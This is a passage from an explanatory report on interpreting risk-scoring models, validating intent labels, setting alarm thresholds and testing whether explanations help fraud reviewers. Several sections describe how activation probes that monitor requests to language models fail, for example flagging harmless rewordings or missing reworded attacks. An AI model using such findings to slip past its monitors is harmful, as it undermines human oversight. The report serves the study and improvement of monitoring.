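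These tests can't show that the methods recover any information beyond what is in the input. Li and colleagues also found that when the describing model has knowledge that the model under study lacks, its answers tend to draw on that knowledge. A bank that used a language model with broad knowledge to describe its fraud model's state might get a sensible account of fraud in general instead of a description of that state.

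The study did not cover natural language autoencoders, and some of the evidence for them is harder to explain away. The rhyme test changed what the model wrote, and the text given to the auditing agents didn't state the hidden motive. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on their main accuracy tests too. Those tests are useful for comparing versions of the method, but they can't establish how much the vector adds.

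### Customer and transaction embeddings

All of these experiments used text. The studies applied sparse autoencoders to search encoders and a language model, and natural language autoencoders only to language models. None tested its method on embeddings of customers or transactions, so their accuracy figures don't apply to a system like TREASURE or Antom's.

Sparse autoencoders would be the easier of the two to adapt, because training one requires only a collection of vectors. For labelling, a person or language model would have to compare payment histories instead of reading passages. The histories may share a timing pattern or a ratio that is hard to see in a list of records.

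A natural language autoencoder starts from a model that can already write text, which a transaction encoder cannot do, so the bank would have to train a separate language model to read the encoder's vectors. Li and colleagues tried something similar by having one language model read another's activations. On the currency questions, LIT was right 79% of the time when Llama 3 read its own activations, but never when Ministral read Llama 3's activations. Each description also runs to about 500 tokens, which is practical for a disputed case but not for every payment.

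### Using a description as a lead

Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming those themes by other means, and a bank or employer could follow the same advice.

1. **Check the facts against the record.** If a description mentions a cash advance, look for it in the account. A false detail doesn't make the theme wrong, but nobody should copy the detail into a case file.
2. **Look at weak and middling examples.** Before relying on a feature's label, read cases from across its range, and some where the label fits but the feature is inactive.
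3. **See whether it comes back.** Retrain the dictionary, or generate the description several times, and set aside anything that appears only once.
4. **Run the decision head on the rebuilt vector.** If the score moves far or crosses the threshold, the description has left out something the decision used.
5. **Repeat the task without the vector.** Give the same language model only the customer's record. If its description is just as good, the vector contributed nothing to it.
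6. **Change the input and rerun the model.** If a label suggests that night-time purchases raised the score, move those purchases to the afternoon in the customer's record and see what happens to the score.

Only the last step tests the decision. If the score doesn't change, the lender has no basis for citing night-time purchases as a reason, however convincing the label was.

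## Judging a system that infers intent

If moving a customer's night-time purchases to the afternoon lowers the score, the bank has learned that its model responds to the time of purchase. The bank still doesn't know why the customer shops at night, and labels such as "evasion", "intends to defraud" and "malicious" are claims about the customer's motives.

### Acts, predictions and purposes

An alert about intent usually combines a report of what someone did, a prediction of a later event and a claim about the person's purpose. Records can confirm what the person did, and later events will show whether the prediction was right, but logs don't record the person's purpose.

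| Setting | Act on record | Event to predict | Purpose ascribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | A customer tries two cards at one shop within five minutes | A chargeback | "Intends to defraud" |
| Insider-risk monitoring | An employee copies 400 files to a private drive | The files turn up outside the company | "Intends to steal data" |
| Customer service | A customer asks about exit fees | The customer closes the account within a month | "Wants to leave" |
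| Screening requests to an AI model | A user asks how a well-known break-in worked | The user attacks a computer system | "Malicious" |

Inferring purpose from an act went badly wrong in Michigan, where the state used a system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims between 2013 and 2015. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), MiDAS could stop payment when the agency received conflicting information about a material fact. Such a conflict arises when an employer and a worker report different dates, and either may have made an honest mistake. Yet the finding against claimants was "intentional misrepresentation", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

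IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* reports that MiDAS decided 40,195 fraud cases by algorithm alone and got 85% of them wrong. In another 22,589 cases with some human involvement, 44% of the fraud findings were false. Other counts cover different cases. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 47.5% for the cases it had reviewed that year, from a group of about 28,000. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the peak error rate at 93% and describes a $20 million settlement. MiDAS inferred intent from a mismatch between two records, which did not require an embedding. A system that uses embeddings can make the same error, and the mismatch is harder to see in a vector.

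Similar claims are made about software for monitoring employees. Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management triage agent* ranks alerts by the content of activities and the "potential intent behind them". Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* lists inputs that include data movement, communication patterns and employment status or role. These are acts and circumstances, so the agent infers intent from them, and Microsoft acknowledges that some of the activity might be justified. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American industry association, describes language tools that search staff messages for early signs of "intent to cause harm". It also warns that such tools can misread behaviour, and that acting on a false alarm carries reputational and legal risk.

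In *Detecting and Identifying Insider Threats*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA instead bases detection on "observable, concerning behaviors" and notes that almost everyone goes through stressful events, mostly without doing any harm. This is fairer to employees, who can dispute whether they copied files but can hardly prove that they lacked an intention.

A worrying act can have an innocent explanation that is recorded elsewhere. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) mentions a controversy over CISA's acting director, who uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exemption. If an alert listed the upload but not the exemption, the upload would look like a leak.

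### Where the labels came from

A model learns to recognise intent from labelled examples, so a reviewer needs to know who labelled them and how that person could tell.

The best person to say what someone intended is usually that person. For *Act2Intention* (2026), a dataset of phone use, participants stated their own intentions, and software paired each statement with the actions it recorded until the participant next switched apps. Similarly, a customer-service system that infers "wants to leave" can ask the customer, whose answer confirms or corrects the label. Fraudsters won't answer honestly, so fraud labels have to come from someone else.

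*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) creates labelled examples by first choosing a class, such as benign, abusive or malicious, and then having a language model write an interaction to fit it. A later check discards examples with too little evidence for their class. This method can produce useful hard cases, such as an innocent request to analyse attack text for a security team. But nobody with real malicious intent wrote the malicious examples, so a classifier trained on them learns to recognise a language model's version of malice. Insider-threat research has the same problem because its standard benchmark, the CERT dataset, consists of synthetic emails, logins and file records (*OrgForge-IT*, 2026).

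Labels taken from investigations are better, provided the investigators can label a case uncertain. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) applies this principle to 182,699 records about add-ons for AI agents. It reserves "malicious" for records whose source supports a finding of intentional or unauthorised behaviour, and has separate labels for vulnerable, dual-use and uncertain cases. In total, 8,779 records are labelled malicious and 29,840 uncertain. Counting the uncertain records as malicious would have made that class more than four times as large, and a bank that labels every unexplained payment as fraud inflates its fraud class in the same way.

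Outcomes can confirm a predicted event more easily than an inferred intent. A chargeback proves that a customer disputed a payment, but customers also dispute honest payments when they don't recognise the shop's name on a statement. Evidence of intent has to come from something else, such as a forged document or an admission. If the system blocks the payment, there may be no outcome to check. Ant International avoided this problem with a test period in which no model intervened. A bank without such a period could let through a small random sample of low-value payments that it would normally block. Investigators who haven't seen the score should also judge some cases, since a label based on the score can't confirm it.

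Sometimes the company can leave purpose out of its decision. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of AI systems, replaces the question of whether a user wants to do something harmful with whether the user has accumulated the components of something harmful, which the company can check in the records.

### Validating "intends to defraud"

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticises the habit of taking a convenient quantity, such as the cosine between two embeddings, and calling it "creativity" or "bias". It reviews 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text. None fully showed that its measure was distinct from nuisance factors such as topic and style, although 11 offered partial evidence. The paper proposes a three-phase validation protocol, which an insurer could apply to a model that reads claim letters and scores each one for "intends to defraud".

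In the first phase, the insurer defines the concept, for example as "the claimant knows that a material statement is false and makes it to obtain money". This definition excludes bad memory, missing paperwork and honest mistakes. The insurer also lists what might distort the score, such as the type of claim, the writer's fluency and the length of the letter. Experts then review proven frauds, proven honest claims and borderline cases, and judge which cues seem to produce the high scores.

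The second phase reduces the influence of those distortions. The insurer can replace names with placeholders or embed only the relevant passages. Li, Yu and colleagues also propose *counterfactual neutralization*, which subtracts the score of a rewritten text:

adjusted score = f(original letter) − f(neutral rewrite)

A system might score a letter's embedding for fraudulent intent and give a letter about a stolen phone 0.81. A language model could then rewrite the letter to remove its contradictory dates while keeping the theft, the tone and the length. If the rewrite scores 0.74, the contradiction accounts for only 0.07, and most of the score came from something else in the letter. This test is only as reliable as the rewrite. Someone must also decide first which words express the intent, and a careful fraudster's letter may contain none.

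The third phase has five checks.

| Check | For "intends to defraud" | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Rescore the letters with a similar encoder and trivial changes of format | Scores move noticeably |
| Agreement with an independent measure | Compare scores with the findings of investigators who haven't seen them | Weak agreement, or investigators who disagree with each other |
| Distinctness | Predict the score from topic, style and length, then test whether it adds anything to them | Those three explain most of the score |
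| Known groups | Compare proven frauds with proven honest claims | Their scores overlap heavily |
| Later outcomes | Test whether the score predicts forged receipts that come to light later | It also predicts something irrelevant, such as how fast staff reply |

Li, Yu and colleagues treat distinctness as the main diagnostic and demonstrate it with a gratitude score for Reddit comments. A comment's length and style explained 2.5% of the variation in the score, while topic alone explained 77.6%. Adding the score to these variables still raised the AUROC for predicting the human label from 0.966 to 0.983, so the score contained some information the other variables lacked.

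The 77.6% figure is less damning than it looks, because the topic variables came from the comments' words, and "thanks" is direct evidence of gratitude. The insurer couldn't use that defence, because "stolen phone" is a topic but isn't evidence of lying. If topic explained three-quarters of the fraud score, the insurer should assume it has built a detector of certain types of claim until the other checks show otherwise.

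### When the score follows the wording

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) ran tests like these on probes that label requests to language models "malicious". The probes were at least 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content with something harmless and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly accepted only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions. Paraphrasing them to change their form as well raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%.

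Alarming words caused errors too. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions such as "How to kill a Python process". On familiar data, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes. Each probe had been trained on one harmful collection and one harmless collection that differed in style as well as content, so it could do well in training without learning anything deeper than wording. The results are therefore evidence of a problem with that training data at least as much as with probes in general.

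Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect of the source by combining 18 datasets, of which six contained only malicious requests and five only benign ones. A probe can then often predict the label from the dataset alone. The AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary testing, with every dataset represented in training, to 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. An insurer can run the same test by holding out all the letters from one branch, investigator or type of claim.

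Giving a score the right name doesn't solve this. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds an instruction after each request, telling the language model to sort the request into one of two classes, and then applies the probe. With Llama 3.1, calling the classes "malicious" and "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points out of 100, and calling them "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6. The real names helped more at strict thresholds. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe measures actual harmfulness.

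### Why the vector holds no extra evidence of purpose

A model's internal state cannot reveal a person's purpose when different purposes produce the same input. In the payment model from the first section, a large amount on a new device gives the vector (3, 2), whether the buyer is a thief with a stolen card or a customer buying a laptop on a new phone. Every score computed from that vector is therefore the same for both.

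Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the general result as

I(Y; A | O) = 0

*O* is everything the model received, *A* is the activation (the vector inside the model) and *Y* is what the monitor is meant to detect, such as a purpose. The formula means that someone who already has *O* learns nothing more about *Y* from *A*, because a fixed model computes *A* from *O*. Any rule that uses the activation is therefore also a rule that uses the input. The model may have learned from millions of other cases what such an input usually means, but that is general knowledge rather than further evidence about this person.

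Activations can still make the evidence much easier to use. Gao compared monitors for high-stakes requests at the same threshold setting. A monitor that used only words from the input caught 38% of these requests, while one that also used activations caught 64%. The activations contained no new facts, but a simple classifier could extract more from them than from the words.

A vector may also reflect facts missing from the reviewer's screen, such as earlier payments, and the reviewer then needs to see those.

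### Two probes built as alarms

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained a probe on the internal states of Llama 3.3 to find conversations that might lead to significant harm. That risk is a property of the situation rather than of anyone's intent, so a patient asking about chest pain is in a high-stakes conversation without meaning any harm. The probe's mean AUROC was above 0.91 on datasets unlike its synthetic training data, and it used about a millionth of the compute of comparable language-model monitors.

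GPT-4o labelled the conversations by rating each from 1 to 10, and the team discarded those rated 4 to 7 or labelled with low confidence. People who checked a sample largely agreed with GPT-4o, but real traffic includes the ambiguous cases that the test left out. The probe also misclassified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and its classification changed when the team deleted "emergency". At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model tested. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe shouldn't be used alone where false alarms directly affect users, but could be a first filter that takes little compute.

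The findings in Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed probes that now screen requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The probe the team selected for further study missed 8.6% of short attack requests. How often it flagged innocent users depended heavily on what they were asking about.

| Innocent requests | False alarms |
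|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 6.7% |
| Longer conversations about cybersecurity | 11.5% |

The difference is partly deliberate. In setting the threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests 25 times the weight of those on security questions. That keeps alarms rare for most users, but a security teacher is about ten times as likely as an ordinary programmer to trigger one with an innocent question. Security experts labelled the short requests and marked "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" as an attack. They could judge what the user was asking for but not why, since a student might type the same words before testing a practice website.

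### How a good ranking can make a poor alarm

AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but an alarm uses only one, usually a strict one. Gao's combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of high-stakes inputs at a setting meant to keep false alarms below 5%. The words-only monitor's AUROC was 0.940, less than 0.02 lower, but the two monitors' detection rates differed by 26 percentage points.

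Gao had few innocent cases for setting the threshold and had to place it cautiously, so only 0.7% of innocent inputs set off the alarm. With more innocent cases, the monitor might have caught more than 64% of high-stakes inputs within the same 5% limit on false alarms.

**When bad cases are rare.** Even excellent detection can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones with false alarms on 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests:

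| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 90 | 10 |
| Innocent requests | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,089 alerts, 90 are right, so the monitor's *precision*, the share of its alerts that are right, is about 8%. For half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Precision on a test set can be very misleading when the cases a system looks for are rarer in use than in the test. Half the cases in the tests by McKenzie and colleagues were high-stakes. With that mix, if a probe catches 43% of high-stakes cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 98% of its alerts are correct. If only 1 case in 1,000 were high-stakes, about 4% would be.

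A second check can remove most of the false alerts. If an equally accurate, independent check examined the 1,089 alerts, it would flag 81 bad requests and about 10 innocent ones, for a precision of 89%. The two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 bad requests. But a second model that reads the same text may make the same mistakes, so the company has to measure the improvement on real alerts.

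**When the system checks the same person repeatedly.** If each of *n* independent checks has a false-alarm rate *p*, the chance that an innocent case triggers at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system wrongly flags an innocent person in 5% of checks, and the checks are independent, the chance that it flags that person at least once is 40% over ten checks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% over twenty. Real checks on one person are rarely independent. If the same innocent people trigger the alarm every time, ten checks flag 5% of innocent people, and if no one triggers it twice, they flag 50%. You therefore can't tell from the false-alarm rate per check how many innocent people the system flags. An employer that screens staff weekly with a false-alarm rate of 1% could flag 41% of its innocent employees in a year, if the checks were independent. It should count flagged employees directly.

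### Certifying a threshold

Before using an alarm, a company can test whether its threshold keeps false alarms within a stated limit. The simplest way is to set the threshold at the highest score among *m* innocent cases not used in training. Suppose 5% of all innocent cases score above some level. The chance that *m* randomly chosen ones all score at or below it is 0.95ᵐ, which drops below 5% when *m* reaches 59. With 59 such cases, the company can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of innocent cases will exceed its threshold.

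A limit of 10% needs 29 independent cases, and a limit of 1% needs 299. Ten letters from one claimant count as one case. If a single alarm is enough for the company to flag the claimant, it should use the highest of that claimant's ten scores. With too few cases, the procedure should set no threshold. One of Gao's tests had only 23 cases, so the procedure set none, and Gao did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

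The certificate covers only false alarms, so a threshold can pass and still catch very little. The certificate also holds only if future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In another of Gao's tests, thresholds certified for a 10% false-alarm rate flagged 18.7% to 20% of innocent cases. A company should therefore recheck the rate after launch and whenever its customers, products or model change.

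### What the reviewer should see

If the screen shows "Evasion: 0.94" for the customer who tries several cards, the reviewer can agree with the inferred purpose but has almost nothing to check. A better alert would contain the following (the figures are invented).

| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| Acts | The customer tried three cards at the same shop between 14:02 and 14:09. All three are in the customer's name. |
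| Innocent alternatives | The shop's terminal may have failed, or the customer may have reached a spending limit. The decline codes will show which. |
| Measured precision | Of 500 alerts of this type last quarter, investigators confirmed fraud in 41, cleared 398 and left 61 unresolved. |

Precision here is at least 8%, and would be 20% if every unresolved case were fraud. It should be measured on recent alerts of the same type at the current threshold, because precision at another threshold or in a laboratory test could be very different.

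None of this requires the word "evasion." If the reviewer later finds a forged document or obtains an admission, they can record a purpose and the evidence for it in the case file.

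## Giving explanations to reviewers and measuring what they do with them

An alert that lists a customer's acts, some possible innocent explanations for them and the alert's measured precision gives a reviewer more to check than a label does. The reviewer may still not make better decisions, and few researchers have tested whether explanations help. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that only 128 of the 18,254 explainable AI papers in a research database, or 0.7%, tested a method with people.

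The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their search terms left out "user study", a common name for such a test. They note that even a tenfold undercount would bring the figure to only 7%. An earlier survey they cite found tests with users in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. Some of the tests were also weak, for example asking people only whether they thought a method was explainable.

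### The Feedzai and Porto experiment

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, from Feedzai and the University of Porto, ran one of the larger tests. They showed people the eight versions of Shapley values that they had already compared by computer. The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews, using data on card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Every screen showed the model's score and the facts of the case. Except in a control condition, screens also showed a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short reason codes such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

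The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For accuracy and confidence, the comparison is with no explanation. For clarity, it is with the average explanation.

| How the version fills in missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average case | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
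| Marginal sampling, one feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Past cases with a chosen kind of output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised confidence, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. If a reviewer would otherwise feel strongly confident in 40% of cases, an odds ratio of 1.55 raises that to about 51%.

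The accuracy estimates are imprecise. For conditional sampling, the reported standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio. A reviewer who was right 75% of the time without an explanation could be right anywhere from 67% to 81% of the time with one. The experiment shows no sign of a benefit, but it can't rule out a modest one.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret the extra confidence as a risk of automation bias. The warning is fair, but the experiment didn't measure the bias directly. Participants saw the score in every condition, so we don't know what they would have decided without it. They were much less accurate when the score was further from the truth, but this could mean that they followed the score or that those cases were hard for everyone.

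The usual quality metrics didn't predict which explanations people would find clear or reassuring. The version that uses past cases with a chosen kind of output did best on the test that adds features back in order of importance, but participants rated it among the most confusing. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. A bank still needs deletion tests to check faithfulness, but it can't use them to predict whether an explanation will help its staff.

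Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. As in the computer tests, the models used named, tabular features rather than embeddings. Reviewers might benefit more from explanations of embedding models, because a model that uses hundreds of past payments draws on more data than anyone can read in a minute, but they might also find those explanations harder to check.

### Earlier tests with fraud analysts

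In two older experiments, the same three professional analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer. The payments had mid-range scores from the retailer's model, which were too uncertain for automatic approval or rejection. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), the analysts were right 62% of the time with the payment data alone, 51% when they also saw the score, and 57% to 60% when they saw an explanation too. Explanations seemed to restore some of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

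In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the test under more realistic conditions. Half the payments in the first experiment were fraudulent, while the second used the actual rate of 15%. Analysts could now pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they did at work. The team also added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Each condition had 500 payments.

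| What analysts saw | Possible revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 s |
| With TreeSHAP (Shapley values for trees) | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter (another attribution method) | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 s |

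The score made analysts faster, and the explanations slowed them down again without significantly changing the losses. TreeSHAP explanations added 16 seconds per payment, or more than four hours per 1,000 payments. Yet analysts felt sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with the genuine explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone. They recognised that the placebo explanations were poor, but performed about as well with them as with the genuine ones.

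Accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, a higher rate than any in the table. LIME had the highest accuracy and also the largest losses, so a company that measured only accuracy could have chosen it. Accuracy and losses diverged because the revenue measure counts a missed fraud at three times the payment's value and a wrongly blocked payment at 0.8 times.

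With only three analysts, neither experiment can establish much on its own. The analysts also went through the conditions in sequence, so some of the differences may come from practice. In interviews afterwards, they told Amarasinghe and colleagues that explanations did help them find where to look. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) reports that each payment had 112 features, of which the explanations listed six. The analysts wanted the screen to show the relevant data more prominently, and they wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

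### When an explanation can add information

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that explanations, like activations, add nothing for an ideal reader who already has the case's data and the model's prediction. An explanation can therefore help only if the reviewer lacks some of the data or can't make full use of it.

In the worked example of the stopped payment, the reason "new device" gives the analyst a new fact if the screen shows the amount but not the device. If the screen shows both, the explanation can only direct the analyst's attention or save some work. The analyst may also know something the model doesn't, such as that the customer registered a new phone at a branch that morning. If the explanation attributes 3 of the 7 points to the device, the analyst can see which part of the score this fact undermines and ask for a rerun with a known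 device, which gives a fraud probability of 0.27.

When a model uses long payment histories that the reviewer's screen doesn't show, the reviewer could learn a lot from a reason such as "four cash advances in the past week", provided the model really used those advances.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. In one, people saw an AI model's prediction and judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Highlighting the words that most influenced its prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over the prediction alone, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8, but highlighting *random* words also raised it by 7.

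Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is genuine, so most of that gain probably came from people following the prediction more often. Following it helped because the model was right 87% of the time, while unaided people were right only 51% of the time. The contents of the genuine highlights may have added about three points, but this is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. With a poor model, the same increase in trust would have made decisions worse.

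In two tasks where people judged whether a product review was positive or negative, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People were already good at this, and Guo and colleagues calculated that the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgments reflected. A company can make a similar calculation before it builds anything. It collects decisions that reviewers made without seeing explanations, on cases with known outcomes, then tests whether the decision and the explanation together predict the outcome better than the decision alone. If they don't, the explanation offers no new evidence, although it could still help reviewers use the data they already have.

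One of their demonstrations did explain a learned representation. The task was to use descriptions of a small language model's sparse-autoencoder features to tell whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The three most important features contained nearly all the useful information, yet showing them raised accuracy by only 2 points, and showing five raised it by 4. The reviewer was a language model, so the result reveals little about how people would do.

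### Three ways to arrange a review

Reviewers usually see the model's score before deciding, so the company can't tell afterwards whether a reviewer who agreed with the score reached the same conclusion independently or simply accepted it.

A second design has the reviewer record a provisional decision, then see the score and revise the decision if necessary. This records the reviewer's independent judgment and every change to it, but people tend to stick to what they have written. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI's answer contradicted a person's own judgment, the person adopted it only 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

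In their proposed alternative, a person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that decision stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI advice. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases. They disagree in 38%, and the second person gets 70% of those right, which adds 26.6 points and brings accuracy to about 83%. If a single person received the AI's answer as advice and responded at the rates above, accuracy would be about 75%.

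The gain in the real data was smaller, averaging 4.5 points and ranging from 0.2 to 6.6. Separate judgments still did better than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. The three worse results were all on the hotel reviews, where a second person did little better than chance. For dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain advice, while separate judgments added 3 points.

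The design needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to senior staff, who would then see only the disputed cases. They calculated all these results by recombining judgments people had already made, so the design still needs a trial in a working office.

Its main weakness is that when the AI was wrong, accuracy was about 12 points lower than with ordinary advice. This happened because people and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases, and the second person rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time. When the AI was right, accuracy was about 10 points higher. On these averages, separate judgments give higher accuracy than ordinary advice only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI in the ten datasets was right 77% of the time.

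A queue of fraud alerts can easily fall below that level. If only 8% of alerts are right, as in the earlier example, the AI labels every case as fraud and is wrong 92% of the time. Most alerts would then go to a second person. The design suits loan applications better, since the cases include both likely approvals and likely refusals. But none of the ten datasets involved payments or credit, so a lender would have to test it.

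### Case comparisons written by a language model

Analysts often want to know why one payment got a higher risk score than similar ones. In *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, Dou and Cao (2026) have a language model write this explanation from evidence that ordinary software has prepared and checked.

The software first finds the ten most similar past transactions whose risk scores differ from the current one by at least 0.2. For each feature, it then calculates

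contrast = attribution in this case − average attribution in the ten comparison cases

The language model receives these figures as numbered pieces of evidence and must cite them. A separate program checks the citations and format, and the model can correct a failed draft once.

Dou and Cao ran this procedure on 300 simulated transactions, three times each, and all 900 reports passed the checks. When the same language model received the data without the procedure, only 1.8% of its reports used comparison cases that met the rule, and 52.8% used Shapley values. The unguided model was never given the rule, so the contrast is less impressive than it looks. The consistency is still valuable because two analysts who ask about the same payment should get answers on the same basis.

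One transaction with a score of 0.93 shows why the choice of comparison matters. Without the procedure, the model compared it with transactions that scored just as high and named the amount as the strongest reason. With the procedure, the model compared it with transactions that averaged 0.38 and named the customer's average spending over the past day and week. The amount had raised the score in both groups, so it didn't explain the difference. Both reports could be accurate, but only the second answers the analyst's question, and readers can't tell which one does from the quality of the writing.

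Fluent text can also hide other weaknesses. The checking program confirms that a claim matches the recorded evidence, but not that the comparison is sensible. In an earlier check, the ten comparison cases were an average distance of 0.62 from a low-risk transaction and 0.27 from a high-risk one. A summary could sound equally certain about both transactions. The screen should therefore show the comparison cases and their distances beside the text, link each claim to its evidence, and list the facts against the summary's conclusion. In the judgment-first design, the reviewer should also record a provisional decision before reading the summary.

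The workflow used boosted trees with 15 named features. Adapting it to an embedding model would mean choosing what counts as a similar payment. Using distances between embeddings would bring back the problems with cosine similarity, while comparing only the current payments' fields would ignore the histories behind the scores. Dou and Cao leave other kinds of model to future work, along with whether fraud analysts find the summaries useful.

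### Regulators' doubts about human review

Financial regulators have begun to question how much protection a human reviewer provides. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told central bankers in June 2026 that relying on a person to oversee every action of an AI agent is unlikely to be realistic, Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes clear that she was talking about agents that pay and trade by themselves, not about people who review risk scores. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports a broader doubt among executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, who suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop.

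Human decisions nonetheless remain the norm in British finance. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make. The authority's examples of good practice include human oversight and senior managers who are personally responsible for AI systems. These managers have good reason to measure how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

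### Measuring what reviewers catch

A company can measure this by *seeding errors*, which means giving reviewers cases it knows the model got wrong. The procedure below uses closed cases on a copy of the review screen, so no customer is affected.

1. Collect cases with well-established outcomes, including some that the model got wrong. Create further errors by altering an input, such as a device record, and rerunning the model, so that the score and explanation match each other. Leave evidence of the mistake where a careful reviewer would find it.
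2. Keep errors about as common as they are in real work. Reviewers who find a mistake in every other case will search harder than usual.
3. Randomly assign each case to one of three groups: score only, score with explanation, or score with a placebo explanation borrowed from another case. Mix the groups throughout the day, because reviewers speed up with practice.
4. In a further group, have reviewers decide without the score. This shows what the model itself contributes.
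5. Record the decision, the time taken, the reviewer's confidence and which records the reviewer opened.
6. Repeat the test when the model or screen changes, and again after a few months. Amarasinghe's analysts seemed to get better at ignoring explanations as the experiment went on.

The main result is the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. If they catch 60 out of 100, the 95% interval is roughly 50% to 70%:

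0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

That is precise enough to show that review misses many errors, but not to compare two screens. With 100 errors in each group, the uncertainty in the difference between the groups is about 14 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, the company needs about 350 errors per group. It needs more if a few reviewers handle most of the cases, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

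The *override rate*, the share of the model's decisions that reviewers overturn, is easy to collect but not very informative by itself. Suppose two teams each review 2,000 cases, 100 of which contain errors.

| | Errors overturned | Right decisions overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 60 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 7.75% |
| Team B | 8 of 100 | 147 of 1,900 | 7.75% |

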